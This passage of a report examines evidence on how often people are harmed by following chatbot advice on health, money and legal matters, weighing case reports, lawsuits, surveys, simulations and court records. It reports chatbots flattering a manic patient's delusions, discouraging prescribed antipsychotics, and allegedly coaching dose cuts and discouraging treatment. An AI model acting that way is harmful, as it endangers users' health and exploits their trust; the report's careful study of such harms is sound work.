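Surveys are least likely to capture the worst harms. People who died can't answer, and people in intensive care or too ill to concentrate rarely do. Relatives might know what happened, but these surveys asked users about their own experience. Missing a few people who died or were seriously ill would barely change the percentage of users with any problem, but it could leave out most of the deaths.

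Users can also be wrong about what the chatbot caused. They may credit it for curing a sore throat that would have cleared up anyway, or blame its advice for an illness that would have got worse regardless. None of these surveys had a comparison group to correct for this, such as the group that only discussed hobbies in the UK trial by Luettgau and colleagues.

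## What do case reports, lawsuits and complaints show?

Surveys miss most of the worst harm, but some of it appears in medical journals and lawsuits, often in enough detail to examine whether a chatbot was to blame. The medical cases are few, and the lawsuits mostly give the plaintiffs' side.

### The man who gave up table salt

The best-known case is that of a 60-year-old man who poisoned himself with bromide. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) reports that he came to an emergency department because he believed his neighbour was poisoning him. He had no psychiatric history, and at first he didn't mention taking any medicines or supplements. A blood test showed far too much chloride, but his other results weren't consistent with that. With advice from a poison control centre, the doctors concluded that the reading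 was probably false and caused by bromide, which closely resembles chloride. In the early 20th century people took bromide for insomnia and anxiety, and it may have contributed to up to 8% of psychiatric admissions.

Within a day the man was hallucinating and tried to escape, so the hospital held him against his will, and he stayed for three weeks. As he recovered, he explained that he had read about the harms of table salt, which is sodium chloride, and found only advice about cutting down on sodium. He decided to cut out the chloride instead. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months. The bromide in his blood reached 1,700 mg/L, more than 230 times the top of the normal range (7.3 mg/L). Two weeks after leaving hospital, he was stable without medication.

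The doctors never saw the man's conversation with ChatGPT. Based on the dates, they think he used version 3.5 or 4.0. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its suggestions included bromide. The answer included a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. They suspect the answer the man read was about other uses of bromide, such as cleaning. ChatGPT may therefore have given a reasonable answer to a chemistry question, which he then applied to his food.

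News coverage made the case sound more certain than it was. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* states as fact that ChatGPT suggested the swap. It also says that the doctors, in their own test, asked about removing chloride from the diet, but their report says only that they asked what chloride can be replaced with. The difference matters because recommending bromide to someone asking about food is a much worse mistake than listing it as a chemical substitute.

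OpenAI responded by pointing to its terms, according to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*. The terms say that its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition, and that users shouldn't rely on the output as their only source. The company also said it was training its products to encourage people to seek professional advice. The terms may matter in court, but they have little effect on how often people get hurt, since few users read them. Five months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a feature meant for health questions.

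### Did ChatGPT cause the poisoning?

Drug-safety researchers often face this kind of question. *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance* defines an adverse event as any medical problem that follows the use of a medicine, whatever the cause. The event counts as an adverse drug reaction only if there is at least a reasonable suspicion that the medicine caused it.

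Doctors use checklists to judge whether a drug caused a reaction. *Itraconazole-Associated Fixed Drug Eruption in a Patient With Allergic Bronchopulmonary Aspergillosis* applied one, the Naranjo scale, to a patient who developed a skin eruption while taking an antifungal drug. The eruption started after the patient began the drug, got worse with the dose and improved when the patient stopped. Nothing else seemed likely to have caused it, and other doctors had reported similar cases. The drug scored 7, which made it a "probable" cause.

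The bromide case needs two such judgements, one about the bromide and one about the chatbot:

| Test | Did bromide cause the psychosis? | Did ChatGPT lead him to take bromide? |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | He fell ill during three months of use and recovered after he stopped | He says he consulted ChatGPT first |
| Dose | His blood level was in a range that has made other people ill | Nobody knows what the answer recommended, or how strongly |
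| Other causes | He lacked vitamin C, vitamin B12 and folate | He already planned to cut out chloride, and could have read about bromide elsewhere |
| Direct evidence | A blood test for bromide | None, because the chat log is missing |

The dose is strong evidence that the bromide caused the illness. *Risks to human and animal health from the presence of bromide*, a review by the European Food Safety Authority, describes infants who developed skin disease or other ill effects from bromide treatment at blood levels of 890 to 1,230 mg/L. Adults have survived much higher levels, up to about 12,000 mg/L, but with drowsiness, rashes and loss of appetite.

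Bromide almost certainly made the man ill, and the other possible causes are less convincing. A lack of vitamin B12 can cause psychosis, but it wouldn't produce a false chloride reading. He also took an antipsychotic, which could have relieved his symptoms whatever their cause, but he stayed well after the doctors stopped it.

The evidence that ChatGPT caused the harm is weaker. Eichenberger and colleagues argue that a medical expert would hardly have mentioned sodium bromide to a patient looking for a salt substitute. That is a fair criticism of the answer, but it doesn't show what this man would have done without a chatbot. He was already running his own experiment, and an ordinary web search for chloride substitutes might have led him to the same chemical. ChatGPT probably contributed, and "influenced", the word used in the report's title, is about as strong a claim as the evidence supports.

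### Other published cases

A chat log is useful evidence, but it isn't conclusive. In *Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT* (2024), Saenger, Hunger and colleagues had part of the log for a 63-year-old man who had a mini-stroke, a brief loss of blood flow to the brain that often comes before a full stroke. He had several episodes of double vision in the days after a procedure for an irregular heartbeat. The doctor who had performed it called the episodes harmless after-effects, but told him to see a GP or go to the emergency department if they came back.

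His symptoms came back. The man already suspected a stroke, but he hoped ChatGPT would offer a milder explanation and save him the trip. He asked whether visual disturbance was possible after the procedure. ChatGPT 3.5 answered that it was, that it usually went away by itself, and that he should tell his doctor. He stayed at home. About 24 hours later he had a third episode and called an ambulance. Scans showed no sign of a new stroke, his symptoms cleared completely, and he went home after two days.

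"Caused by ChatGPT" is too strong a description of this case. The chatbot repeated the doctor's reassurance, and both had told the man to contact a doctor. Still, he said the chatbot's answer relieved him and was easier to understand than the doctor's explanation, so it may well have settled a decision he was unsure about. The delay left him untreated for a day while his risk of a stroke was high. He suffered no lasting injury, so a strict count of actual harms would exclude him, even though the same choice could have disabled someone else.

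*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) draws on a much fuller transcript. The patient, a man in his thirties, became manic after taking magic mushrooms, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. He slept about five hours over six nights and came to believe that his brain had been perfected. Much of what GPT-4o wrote flattered his delusions, which is closer to harm from companionship than harm from advice. But it also discouraged him from taking olanzapine, an antipsychotic that the emergency department had prescribed, and recommended supplements. He refused the drug and said the chatbot had influenced his decision.

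This is unusually good evidence that a chatbot gave unsafe medical advice and that the patient acted on it. It is less clear that the advice harmed him. The doctors detained him because he was a danger to himself or others, and he agreed to take olanzapine once he was on the ward, so his refusal seems to have delayed his treatment only briefly. He later stopped taking it against medical advice and still recovered. Shah and Morrin call the chatbot's contribution to his illness speculative and consider the drugs a more likely cause.

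All three patients recovered, at least in the short term, and told their doctors about the chatbot. That is partly because a case report requires a patient who survives, mentions the chatbot and meets a doctor who thinks the case is worth writing up. Someone who dies at home after a falsely reassuring answer is unlikely to become a case report.

No review appears to have counted the published cases. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a broad review from October 2026, found many studies of chatbot accuracy but a lack of direct evidence on the consequences of wrong answers, such as delayed treatment, misuse of medicines, hospital stays and deaths. Most accounts of harm appear in the news or on social media, as Draelos and colleagues point out, and few of those come with medical records.

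### Lawsuits over health advice

Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in July 2026. According to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*, he alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment for symptoms that preceded a nearly fatal pulmonary embolism (a blockage in the arteries of the lungs). He accuses the company of practising medicine without a licence and of putting engagement and profit ahead of safety. OpenAI says that ChatGPT is not intended to replace medical professionals.

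If the allegations are true, this is the kind of harm that tests of under-triage are meant to predict. The chat history should show what ChatGPT wrote, so the court would have better evidence than the doctors had in the bromide case. It is harder to establish whether Winters would otherwise have gone to a doctor, and whether treatment then would have prevented the emergency.

*Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* (Dupré, 2026) describes a second suit, from October, against OpenAI by the family of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle. They allege that ChatGPT coached her on reducing her epilepsy medication and that she then died of a seizure. By 2025 she was exchanging more than 1,500 messages a week with the chatbot. When she asked about cutting up her pills without telling her doctor, it reportedly answered, "yes, you can absolutely do that".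 It claimed that some doctors tolerate this and called it a "self-initiated dosage adjustment". Several medical professionals told the *New York Times* that they had never heard the term.

Those replies would be unsafe for almost anyone on prescription medicine. But Dupré describes them in connection with an antidepressant, so they don't show what ChatGPT wrote about the epilepsy drug. Wan's illness also makes it harder to tell whether the lower dose caused her death. Her medication had been working less well since about 2021, and she was having seizures almost daily, so a fatal one was possible even at the full dose. But cutting the dose of an epilepsy drug does make seizures more likely. The most useful evidence would be how much she had cut the dose, how long before her death, and how much of the drug was still in her blood.

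Wan also told the chatbot that she saw it "as a friend", so her case involves companionship as well as advice. The case still belongs in a count of harm from advice because the family blames specific guidance about doses. Her attachment to the chatbot may have made her more likely to follow that guidance.

CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* reports on a third suit, involving David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old from Washington state. He alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose medications, told him what doses to take and reassured him when he ignored his doctor. Soon after he began consulting it, he was in hospital with mental health problems. That timing is weak evidence that the advice harmed him, because people often start asking about psychiatric drugs because they are already getting worse, and some would end up in hospital soon afterwards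 even if every answer were perfect.

The number of lawsuits is a poor measure of the number of injuries, partly because the law is unclear. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (2026) points out that malpractice law covers bad advice from clinicians, but that there is no equivalent for chatbots. In the United States, a law known as Section 230 protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Whether it also covers chatbots is unsettled, because a user's prompt helps to shape the answer. In the closest precedent in the paper, a Munich court ordered Google in May 2026 to stop repeating false claims about certain publishers that had appeared in its AI summaries. That ruling is preliminary and concerns damage to reputations.

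While the law is this uncertain, someone who lost a week's wages by following a bad answer has little reason to hire a lawyer, so most lawsuits are about deaths and near-deaths. If Winters wins, more people will probably sue, even if chatbots injure no more people than before.

### Complaints and incident registers

Complaining to a regulator is much easier than suing, but few people do it. Gizmodo used a freedom-of-information request to obtain complaints about ChatGPT to the US Federal Trade Commission. There were 93 in the year to mid-2025, when ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users. Some people described mental health problems, but others couldn't cancel a subscription or had fallen for a scam, so fewer than 93 complaints were about harmful health advice.

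These complaints are far too few to measure harm. If skipping a visit on AI advice harmed only one in 1,000 of Gallup's 14 million Americans, about 150 people would be injured for every complaint of any kind. The one in 1,000 is hypothetical, but even a much smaller share would mean far more injuries than complaints. Someone whose infection spread while they waited at home is unlikely to complain to a consumer-protection agency.

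Incident registers collect public reports of AI failures. The best known is the AI Incident Database, where the bromide case is a single incident with five reports attached. Another single incident is based on an estimate from OpenAI that, as WIRED's *OpenAI Says Hundreds of Thousands of ChatGPT Users May Show Signs* (2025) reports, hundreds of thousands of users may show signs of a manic or psychotic crisis every week. Shah and Morrin give the figure as 560,000, or 0.07% of weekly users. In a count of incidents, one man with bromide poisoning has the same weight as all of those people. (OpenAI's estimate also covers everyone who shows such signs, whether or not ChatGPT had anything to do with them.)

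The OECD's monitor overlaps with this database. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), which examines how organisations respond to AI incidents, draws on records from both registers. Both include the death of a 16-year-old whose family sued OpenAI. Another OECD record is about a study by the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, in which ChatGPT gave instructions on drug use and eating disorders to researchers posing as vulnerable teenagers. Adding the two registers would count the death twice and include a test in which no real teenager received the answers.

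The Human Line Project, a support group for people who believe that chatbots have harmed their mental health, also collects accounts through an online form. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed the responses. Of 237, 185 were usable after the researchers removed duplicates and those with too little detail. Most of the harm reported did not involve following advice, but the accounts differed greatly depending on who filled in the form. The share of relatives and friends who mentioned that the affected person had lost insight into their condition was 38 percentage points higher than the share of users who said this of themselves, and people who have lost insight are less able to report it.

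Morrin and colleagues saw an urgent need to examine these accounts because no surveillance data existed for such harms. They call the results a preliminary signal and warn against using them to judge how common the harms are or whether chatbots caused them.

### Why the counts don't produce a rate

The most obvious problem is that there is no matching count of users to divide the cases by. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026) repeats OpenAI's figure of more than 230 million weekly health users. Dividing the three published cases by 230 million would give a tiny but misleading rate, because it would mix cases from several years with one week of users and assume that every injury leads to a case report.

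Nobody knows how many injuries go unreported for each one that a doctor writes up. The three case reports could represent about 300 people if the ratio is 100 to one, or about 300,000 if it is 100,000 to one.

Hospitals have staff and procedures for recording mistakes, but *A medically grounded LLM agent–based tool to detect patient safety events* cites an estimate that more than 95% of the safety events noted in patients' medical records never reach the official records of such events. Chatbot harm is probably even less likely to be recorded, because no professional sees the advice when the patient gets it. Draelos and colleagues add that hardly anyone will search the patient's chat history after a catastrophe. Legal mistakes are better recorded, because judges often write about it when someone cites a case that doesn't exist.

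Publicity, by contrast, makes some harms look more common than they are. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) searched Google News for reports of people whose mental health got worse while they were using a chatbot. The search went back to November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, but every article included dates from the four months between September 2025 and January 2026. This is probably because journalists had become interested in the subject and because screening the first 100 results of each search favoured recent stories, not because chatbots suddenly became dangerous after almost three harmless years.

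The same review counts some cases more than once. Its 71 articles describe only 36 cases, yet it reports that 35 of the 61 "cases" with enough detail (57.4%) were suicides. There can't be 61 cases among 36, so this must be a share of articles. A death covered in ten articles therefore counts ten times as much as a hospital stay covered in one. The share of suicides among the 36 cases could be quite different.

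Few of these articles contain much that a doctor could check. More than half relied on chat logs or screenshots, which can show what a chatbot wrote, but only one in 61 cited police or medical documents. Chung and colleagues did not verify any of the cases and state that their percentages describe news coverage, not the risk to users.

### How people come to harm

A single well-documented case can prove that something happens, but not how often. The transcript in Shah and Morrin's report shows that a chatbot can talk a patient out of taking a prescribed drug, or at least help him refuse it. The bromide case shows that someone can eat a poison for months after consulting a chatbot about a substitute for an ordinary food, and end up in a psychiatric ward.

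The cases also point to a weakness in safety tests. The man with double vision asked whether visual disturbance was possible after his procedure, and the literal answer was yes. When his doctors asked ChatGPT directly whether it could be a stroke, ChatGPT said it could and told them not to delay seeking care. The bromide patient may have had a similar problem if he asked about chloride without mentioning food. In both cases, the chatbot would have needed to recognise why someone might ask in order to give a better answer. Google's Bard, asked the same question about vision after the procedure, did recommend seeing a doctor right away.

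Several of these people were also looking for an alternative to a doctor's advice or treatment. The man with double vision was dissatisfied with his doctor's explanation, the manic patient was refusing treatment, and according to the lawsuits, Wan and Rosenthal were changing or ignoring what their doctors had prescribed or advised. Safety researchers often give an answer credit for recommending a professional, but that recommendation probably helps least when people have already seen one and didn't like the advice. ChatGPT told the man with double vision to inform his doctor, but his doctor had already called the symptoms harmless.

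## How often do people lose money by following chatbot advice?

In a 2026 survey, 29% of Americans who had acted on a chatbot's financial advice said it hurt their finances. But when economists simulated people who follow such advice every year of their adult lives, nearly all the simulated people built up savings and spread their investments sensibly. Both results can be true, because someone can lose money on one decision and still gain overall over a lifetime.

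### What the surveys measured

The 29% comes from a survey that Harris ran for NerdWallet, a personal-finance website, in June 2026. El Issa and Renter report in *Data* that 496 of the 2,003 adults surveyed had asked a chatbot about personal finance, and that 27% of those 496, or about 134 people, had acted on its advice. Of this group, 39% said the advice they followed most recently had improved their finances, 29% said it had hurt their finances and 32% said it had made no difference.

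The 29% is therefore about 39 people, or 8% of those who had asked a chatbot about money and 2% of everyone in the survey. With a group this small, the true share could be anywhere from about 21% to 37%, and the lead of "improved" over "hurt" could be due to chance.

Intuit Credit Karma, a personal-finance company, surveyed 1,019 adults in August 2025 and got much higher figures for both benefit and harm. *The rise of fin-AI*, an article the company produced that ran in the Miami Herald, reports that 85% of people who had used generative AI for financial advice had acted on it. Of those, 80% said AI had improved their finances and 52% said they had made a poor decision or mistake based on what it told them, so at least 32% must have reported both.

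The news article *80% of Gen Z and millennials are turning to AI for financial* (Coacci, 2025) wrongly applies the 52% to everyone who used AI for financial advice. The figure for that larger group is about 44% (52% of 85%).

The base matters even more for Pearl.com's 2025 poll of 2,000 people, in which 19% had lost more than $100 by following AI's financial advice. The headline of Kessel (2025), *Nearly 1 in 5 People Who Took Financial Advice from AI Lost*, presents the 19% as a share of people who took such advice, but the text presents it as a share of Americans in general. The Ohio Society of CPAs reports that 20% of respondents had acted on financial advice from AI. If the 19% is a share of that group, about 4% of all respondents lost that much. If it is a share of everyone polled, almost all the people who acted on the advice would have lost money, unless the 20% covers a shorter period.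 The poll's medical results have the same problem.

None of these results separates bad advice from bad luck. Pearl let respondents decide what counted as "bad advice" and didn't ask how they had lost the money. About a fifth said they bought cryptocurrency on AI's suggestion, so some of the losses were probably falls in price. If a chatbot recommends a fund that holds shares in hundreds of companies and the market drops 10% the next month, the user has lost money by following advice that many human advisers would have given, though the loss may well be temporary. US shares have fallen in roughly a quarter of calendar years, so many people would report losses even after following sound investment advice.

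Credit Karma's phrase "poor financial decision or mistake" sounds closer to bad advice, but a mistake doesn't always cost money. Users also may not recognize bad advice. In NerdWallet's survey, only 9% of chatbot users said they had received inaccurate information, but about half of the Americans surveyed weren't confident they could judge whether a chatbot's financial advice was accurate.

NerdWallet's 8% is the most useful of these figures, because it has a clear base and concerns a single occasion. It probably overstates how many users bad advice has hurt. It includes losses from market falls, and it rests on only 39 people out of 2,003, few enough that careless answers, a known problem in online surveys, could account for many of them. But it also leaves out earlier losses and money people never realised they had missed.

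### A lifetime of following the advice

Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) studied the advice itself in *AI Financial Advice*. They asked 1,000 US adults to write three messages to a chatbot: one describing their finances, one asking how much to spend and save, and one asking how to invest. They kept 952 sets of messages. Most were short and vague, and only about a third of the descriptions of finances included a dollar amount.

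The researchers then simulated 1,000 people from age 22 to 89, using US data on pay, job losses, taxes and investment returns. Each simulated year has five steps:

1. The program starts with a person's age, job status, income and savings.
2. It picks the messages of a real respondent in a similar position and replaces the figures with those of the simulated person.
3. GPT-5.2 answers in up to 200 words.
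4. A smaller model turns the answer into dollar amounts to spend, to save and to put into each type of investment.
5. The program draws the next year's income, job status and investment returns at random, and the cycle starts again.

In one example, the simulated person is 26, takes home $62,223 a year and has $24,380 saved. The messages come from a 25-year-old who wants to go out more without running down savings. GPT-5.2 suggests an emergency fund of three to six months of essential expenses, investing perhaps 15% to 25% of gross pay, and a separate account for fun. The smaller model turns this advice into a budget of $44,378 for spending, $5,400 for safe savings and $12,445 for stock funds. A year later, the simulated person has about $43,300.

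In the simulation, virtually everyone who followed the advice every year had more than $10,000 by the age of 30, while more than a fifth of the actual respondents in every age group had less than that. A third of respondents owned no shares, whereas nearly all the simulated people did, mostly through diversified funds. The advice would have led few respondents to gamble, because people who followed it and held individual stocks, cryptocurrency or gold kept only 2% to 3% of their wealth in each. Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra gave similar results.

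Some of the gain may come from the simulation being easier than real life. Simulated people start without debts and can't borrow, while "debt" was one of the most common words in the real messages. When the researchers applied a single year of advice to the respondents' actual finances, the improvement was much smaller. For example, the share who owned stocks rose by 5 to 10 percentage points.

The advice also had drawbacks that few people would report as a loss. When simulated people lost their jobs, their income fell by about half, and GPT-5.2 advised them to cut their spending by about as much, even if they had plenty of savings. In retirement, more than 98% of the withdrawals it recommended were 4% of savings or less, so people lived more frugally than they needed to. The researchers reduced both problems with a detailed prompt of their own. GPT-5.2's recommended spending also typically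 varied by about $3,200 a year when the researchers sent it the same messages five times.

#### Who gets less from it

The researchers repeated the simulation with messages from one group of people at a time, keeping pay, job losses and market returns the same:

| Messages from | Compared with messages from | Wealth at age 60 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who got at least one of five financial-literacy questions wrong | People who got all five right | $46,000 (4.1%) lower | Less money in stocks |
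| People who had not used AI for financial advice | People who had | $100,000 (5.7%) lower | Lower saving |
| Women | Men | $60,000 (4.1%) lower | Less money in stocks |

Everyone in the simulation follows a chatbot's advice, so the $100,000 is the gap between people who write different messages. It doesn't measure the loss from not using a chatbot. Those who end up with less could still be far better off than they would have been without advice. The gaps for literacy and gender also partly reflect risk, since stocks earn more on average but can fall sharply.

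In an earlier version of the paper, Choukhmane and colleagues give standard errors of about $26,000 to $31,000 for these gaps, so the $100,000 gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but the other two dollar gaps could be. The percentage gaps are more certain.

To find out why women got different advice, the researchers randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to messages that didn't reveal the writer's gender. About two thirds of the difference in the recommended share of stock funds came from what men and women had written, and one third from the label alone. Vereckey's *AI financial advice is surprisingly good* applies this split to the gap in wealth, but the experiment measured only a single year's advice.

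#### What the simulation leaves out

The simulation covers spending, saving and investing, but not insurance, housing or credit. It calculates everyone's taxes and pays their state benefits automatically, so a wrong answer can't lead to a tax penalty or an unclaimed benefit. Nobody in the simulation falls for a scam. In NerdWallet's survey, 14% of people who had asked a chatbot about money said they had followed a link it gave them that seemed suspicious or misleading.

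Simulated people also do exactly what the chatbot suggests, which real people often don't. *AI Consumer Research*, a survey of 5,026 people for the UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, asked what people did after using AI to help choose a financial product. Depending on the product, 14% to 25% said they followed its suggestion, and 62% to 80% said they compared it with other information. People could give more than one answer, so some may have checked the suggestion and then followed it. In the UK trial on health, careers and relationships, by contrast, about three quarters of people followed the advice.

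Checking the advice should catch some errors. But following only part of a sound plan can be worse than ignoring it. If a plan recommends building emergency savings and buying a stock fund, someone who only buys the fund may have to sell it at a low price after losing a job.

### Wrong answers on tax, pensions and consumer rights

Which?, a British consumer organisation, has tested chatbots on many of the questions the simulation omits. In September 2025, its researchers put 40 questions about money, law, health and consumer rights to six AI tools for *ChatGPT and Gemini among AI tools giving risky consumer advice*. Experts marked the 228 answers, and overall scores ranged from 55% for Meta AI to 71% for Perplexity. In 2026, Which? put 15 common money questions to the free versions of five tools. Accuracy scores ranged from 58% for ChatGPT and Perplexity to 67% for Gemini.

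These scores are average marks, so a score of 67% doesn't mean that a third of the answers were wrong. An answer can lose the same number of marks for one expensive error or for several harmless ones. The examples are more informative:

| Question | What went wrong | Possible cost |
|---|---|---|
| How to invest a £25,000 ISA allowance (an ISA is a tax-free account) | ChatGPT and Copilot didn't notice that the limit is £20,000 | A breach of tax rules |
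| How to claim a tax refund | ChatGPT and Perplexity linked to paid refund firms as well as the free official service | High fees |
| Compensation for a delayed flight | All the tools suggested that the airline had to be at fault | Compensation that the passenger never claims |
| What to do about a builder's bad work | Gemini advised withholding money | A breach of contract |
| How to calculate capital gains tax | Copilot and Google's AI Overviews gave rates that ended in October 2024 | Too little money set aside |
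| Travel insurance with an existing illness | ChatGPT and Gemini described a US rule under which insurers look back 60 to 180 days | A rejected claim |

The cost depends heavily on what the user does next. On a taxable gain of £10,000, a higher-rate taxpayer who relied on the old 20% rate would set aside £2,000 but owe £2,400. They would have owed the extra £400 anyway, so they lose only the amount of any interest or penalty for paying late, unless they would have kept the investment had they known the real rate. The insurance error could be far more expensive. UK insurers generally ask about conditions from at least the past two to five years, so a traveller who had heart trouble three years ago and doesn't declare it could have to pay a foreign hospital bill themselves.

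Some people would lose money without knowing it. Laughlin explains in *Can you trust AI?* that the airline must prove that extraordinary circumstances caused a delay, and that even then it may owe passengers money if it could have done more to get them there on time. Passengers who read that they have no claim probably won't make one.

The tests don't show how often ordinary questions produce errors like these. The ISA question contained a deliberate mistake, as did one question in each of the other subjects. Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity corrected the ISA mistake. In the 2026 test, the tools did well on simple questions, such as how much the state pension is worth. Google objected, fairly, that 15 questions are not a representative sample. OpenAI said ChatGPT gave different results when the company tested it with web search turned on. Search could help with outdated tax rates, but a tool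 that searches can still use a poor source. For example, Google's AI Overviews, which appear above ordinary search results, linked to a YouTube video promoting shares.

In another test, reported by Coacci, reviewers at Investing in the Web judged 35% of ChatGPT's answers to 100 finance questions incorrect. FA Magazine's *AI Chatbots Aren't Immune To Giving Bad Money Advice, Studies Find* (2025) describes a test in which four chatbots could answer basic estate planning questions but sometimes struggled with more complicated ones.

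### Few losses leave a record

There are few documented cases of people losing money by following chatbot advice, and none seems to be as detailed as the bromide case. WNYC describes an IT manager in Ohio who asked ChatGPT whether to put more of a pay rise toward debt or retirement savings. It suggested a retirement account, and he took the advice. Whether that was a good choice depends on the interest on his debt and his investment returns over many years, so he may never know if it cost him anything.

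Tax penalties are easier to count because an authority issues them. The Ohio Society of CPAs reports that the IRS had fined people more than $162 million for claiming fraudulent tax credits they had heard about on social media. There is no similar total for penalties from following chatbot advice.

In the UK, people can't take a complaint about a general-purpose chatbot to the Financial Ombudsman, which handles disputes with regulated firms. Only 40% of consumers in the FCA's survey knew they had no formal way to seek redress. Of those who used AI for their personal finances, 41% wrongly believed they had one. Some people may therefore take more risk than they would if they knew that nobody would compensate them. In the FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*, 38% of 666 people aged 18 to 40 who had investments or were considering them thought it was fine to base an investment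 decision only on AI.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) knows that it lacks data on harm. ITPro's *FCA recommends expanded powers to boost financial services AI regulation* reports that the Mills Review, which the FCA commissioned, called for a study, within six months, of how people use general-purpose chatbots to manage their money, including the risk of harm.

### How a household can lose money and still gain

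Suppose a couple keep $20,000 in an account that pays no interest. A chatbot suggests a savings account that pays 4%, and they earn $800 in a year. The chatbot also gets a tax rule wrong, and they pay a $300 penalty. They end the year $500 better off, but Pearl would count them among the people who lost money, because bad advice cost them more than $100. They could tell Credit Karma both that AI had improved their finances and that it had led them into a mistake. Their answer to NerdWallet would depend on which advice they had followed last.

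Whether the chatbot made them better off depends on what they would have done without it:

| Without the chatbot | Result for the year | Effect of using the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| They leave the money where it is | $0 | $500 better off |
| A relative suggests the same savings account, and they get the tax right | $800 gain | $300 worse off |
| They follow a bad tip from social media | $1,000 loss | $1,500 better off |

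The first and third cases are probably common. Fortune (2026) reports that only about a third of US adults who had sought financial advice in the past year went to a professional adviser. In NerdWallet's survey, 22% of chatbot users said a reason for using one was that it cost less than a human expert, and 12% said they had no access to an expert. Choukhmane and colleagues cite research showing that human advice is often expensive, and that some advisers give poor advice or have conflicts of interest.

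Other online advice may be no safer than a chatbot's. In CFP Board's *Bad Online Advice Leads Majority of Americans to Make Regrettable Financial Decisions* (2025), 57% of 1,044 adults said misleading online information had led them to a decision they regretted, and 39% said they had lost at least $250 to bad advice. The CFP Board represents financial planners, who benefit when people distrust free advice, and its survey, like the others, can't separate losses caused by the advice from losses caused by bad luck. Still, the losses it reports are at least as large as those Pearl attributes to AI.

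A chatbot can also help people who never follow a specific recommendation. *Breaking Bad Financial Habits* (2026) describes an experiment in which people discussed their most strongly held financial misconceptions with a chatbot. Their belief in these misconceptions fell and was still lower 10 days later. This result is about beliefs, though, and someone who knows that credit-card debt is expensive may still be unable to pay it off.

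An average gain can hide serious losses. If 90 households each gain $500 and 10 each lose $2,000, the average is a gain of $250, even though one in ten households loses money. The harm from a loss also depends on a household's savings. A $300 penalty could make a family with no savings miss a rent payment, while it would only annoy a couple with $20,000 in the bank.

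## What happens to people who rely on chatbots for legal help?

Courts keep public records of what people file and how their cases end, so researchers can compare the two, which they can't do for medical or financial advice. The records contain more than 2,000 decisions about material that AI invented, and courts dismiss complaints somewhat more often when they look AI-written. But it is still unknown how many people lost a case or a legal right because they used a chatbot.

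### Citing cases that don't exist

The best-documented legal error is citing a court case that a chatbot made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on such material. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports a total of 2,334 cases in late November. In October, the United States accounted for 1,492 of the 2,184 cases then in the database.

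*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that most of the cases involve people representing themselves. In a sample of 50 decisions that Charlotin lists from two weeks in January 2026, 28 (56%) involved self-represented litigants, which gives a rough idea of the share. A separate Canadian count, which probably overlaps with Charlotin's, found 111 decisions, 78% of them involving people without lawyers.

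Courts let most of the 28 people off lightly:

| What the court did | People |
|---|---|
| Gave a warning | 16 |
| No sanction listed | 5 |
| Imposed a fine (500 US dollars and 3,000 Israeli shekels) | 2 |
| Ordered the person to pay costs | 1 |
| Recommended dismissing the lawsuit permanently | 1 |
| Struck out the filings | 1 |
| Ignored the AI-written arguments | 1 |
| Ordered the person to explain the error | 1 |

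Fines are rare over longer periods too. Bloomberg Law's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* reports that US courts had fined at least 24 self-represented litigants between mid-2023 and early 2026. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) reports that New York judges dealt with false AI material in at least 13 cases over a year. Six of those cases involved people without lawyers, and the judges did not impose big fines on them. But penalties can be severe and hard to predict. *Pro Se AI Briefing Errors Met With Varying Outcomes* (Mealey's, 2026) describes three state appeals courts that faced such errors. One dismissed the case, one ordered the person to pay thousands of dollars in legal fees, and one gave a warning.

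A warning does the litigant little harm, and a fake citation doesn't always decide the case. A Texas appeals court could find almost none of the cases cited in one person's brief, but it still considered the merits of the appeal. So although most entries in the database record someone following an unsafe answer, only some record a serious loss.

Both the international and the Canadian totals are minimums. An invented case is counted only if it reaches a court, someone notices it, the judge mentions it in a decision, and a researcher finds that decision. Judges don't always check: in one Kansas case, the court warned a man about AI without establishing whether his brief contained invented material, and Charlotin's software then found at least two examples. His database also leaves out most allegations that a court did not confirm.

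Still, courts have caught only a small share of all self-represented litigants citing invented cases. In the year to September 2025, about 41,500 federal civil cases had a self-represented party. Even if all 1,492 US decisions had come from those cases, that would be only 3.6% of them. The real share must be much lower, because many of the decisions involve lawyers, the decisions cover more than three years, and state courts handle most US lawsuits. Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are many cases, "all things considered".

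The problem also seems to be shrinking. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. By 23 November he had found only 117 for the fourth quarter, although he may find more. He attributes the decline largely to better AI models. But a chatbot that cites only real cases can still recommend a hopeless lawsuit or, as Hicks points out, an argument that hurts the person making it.

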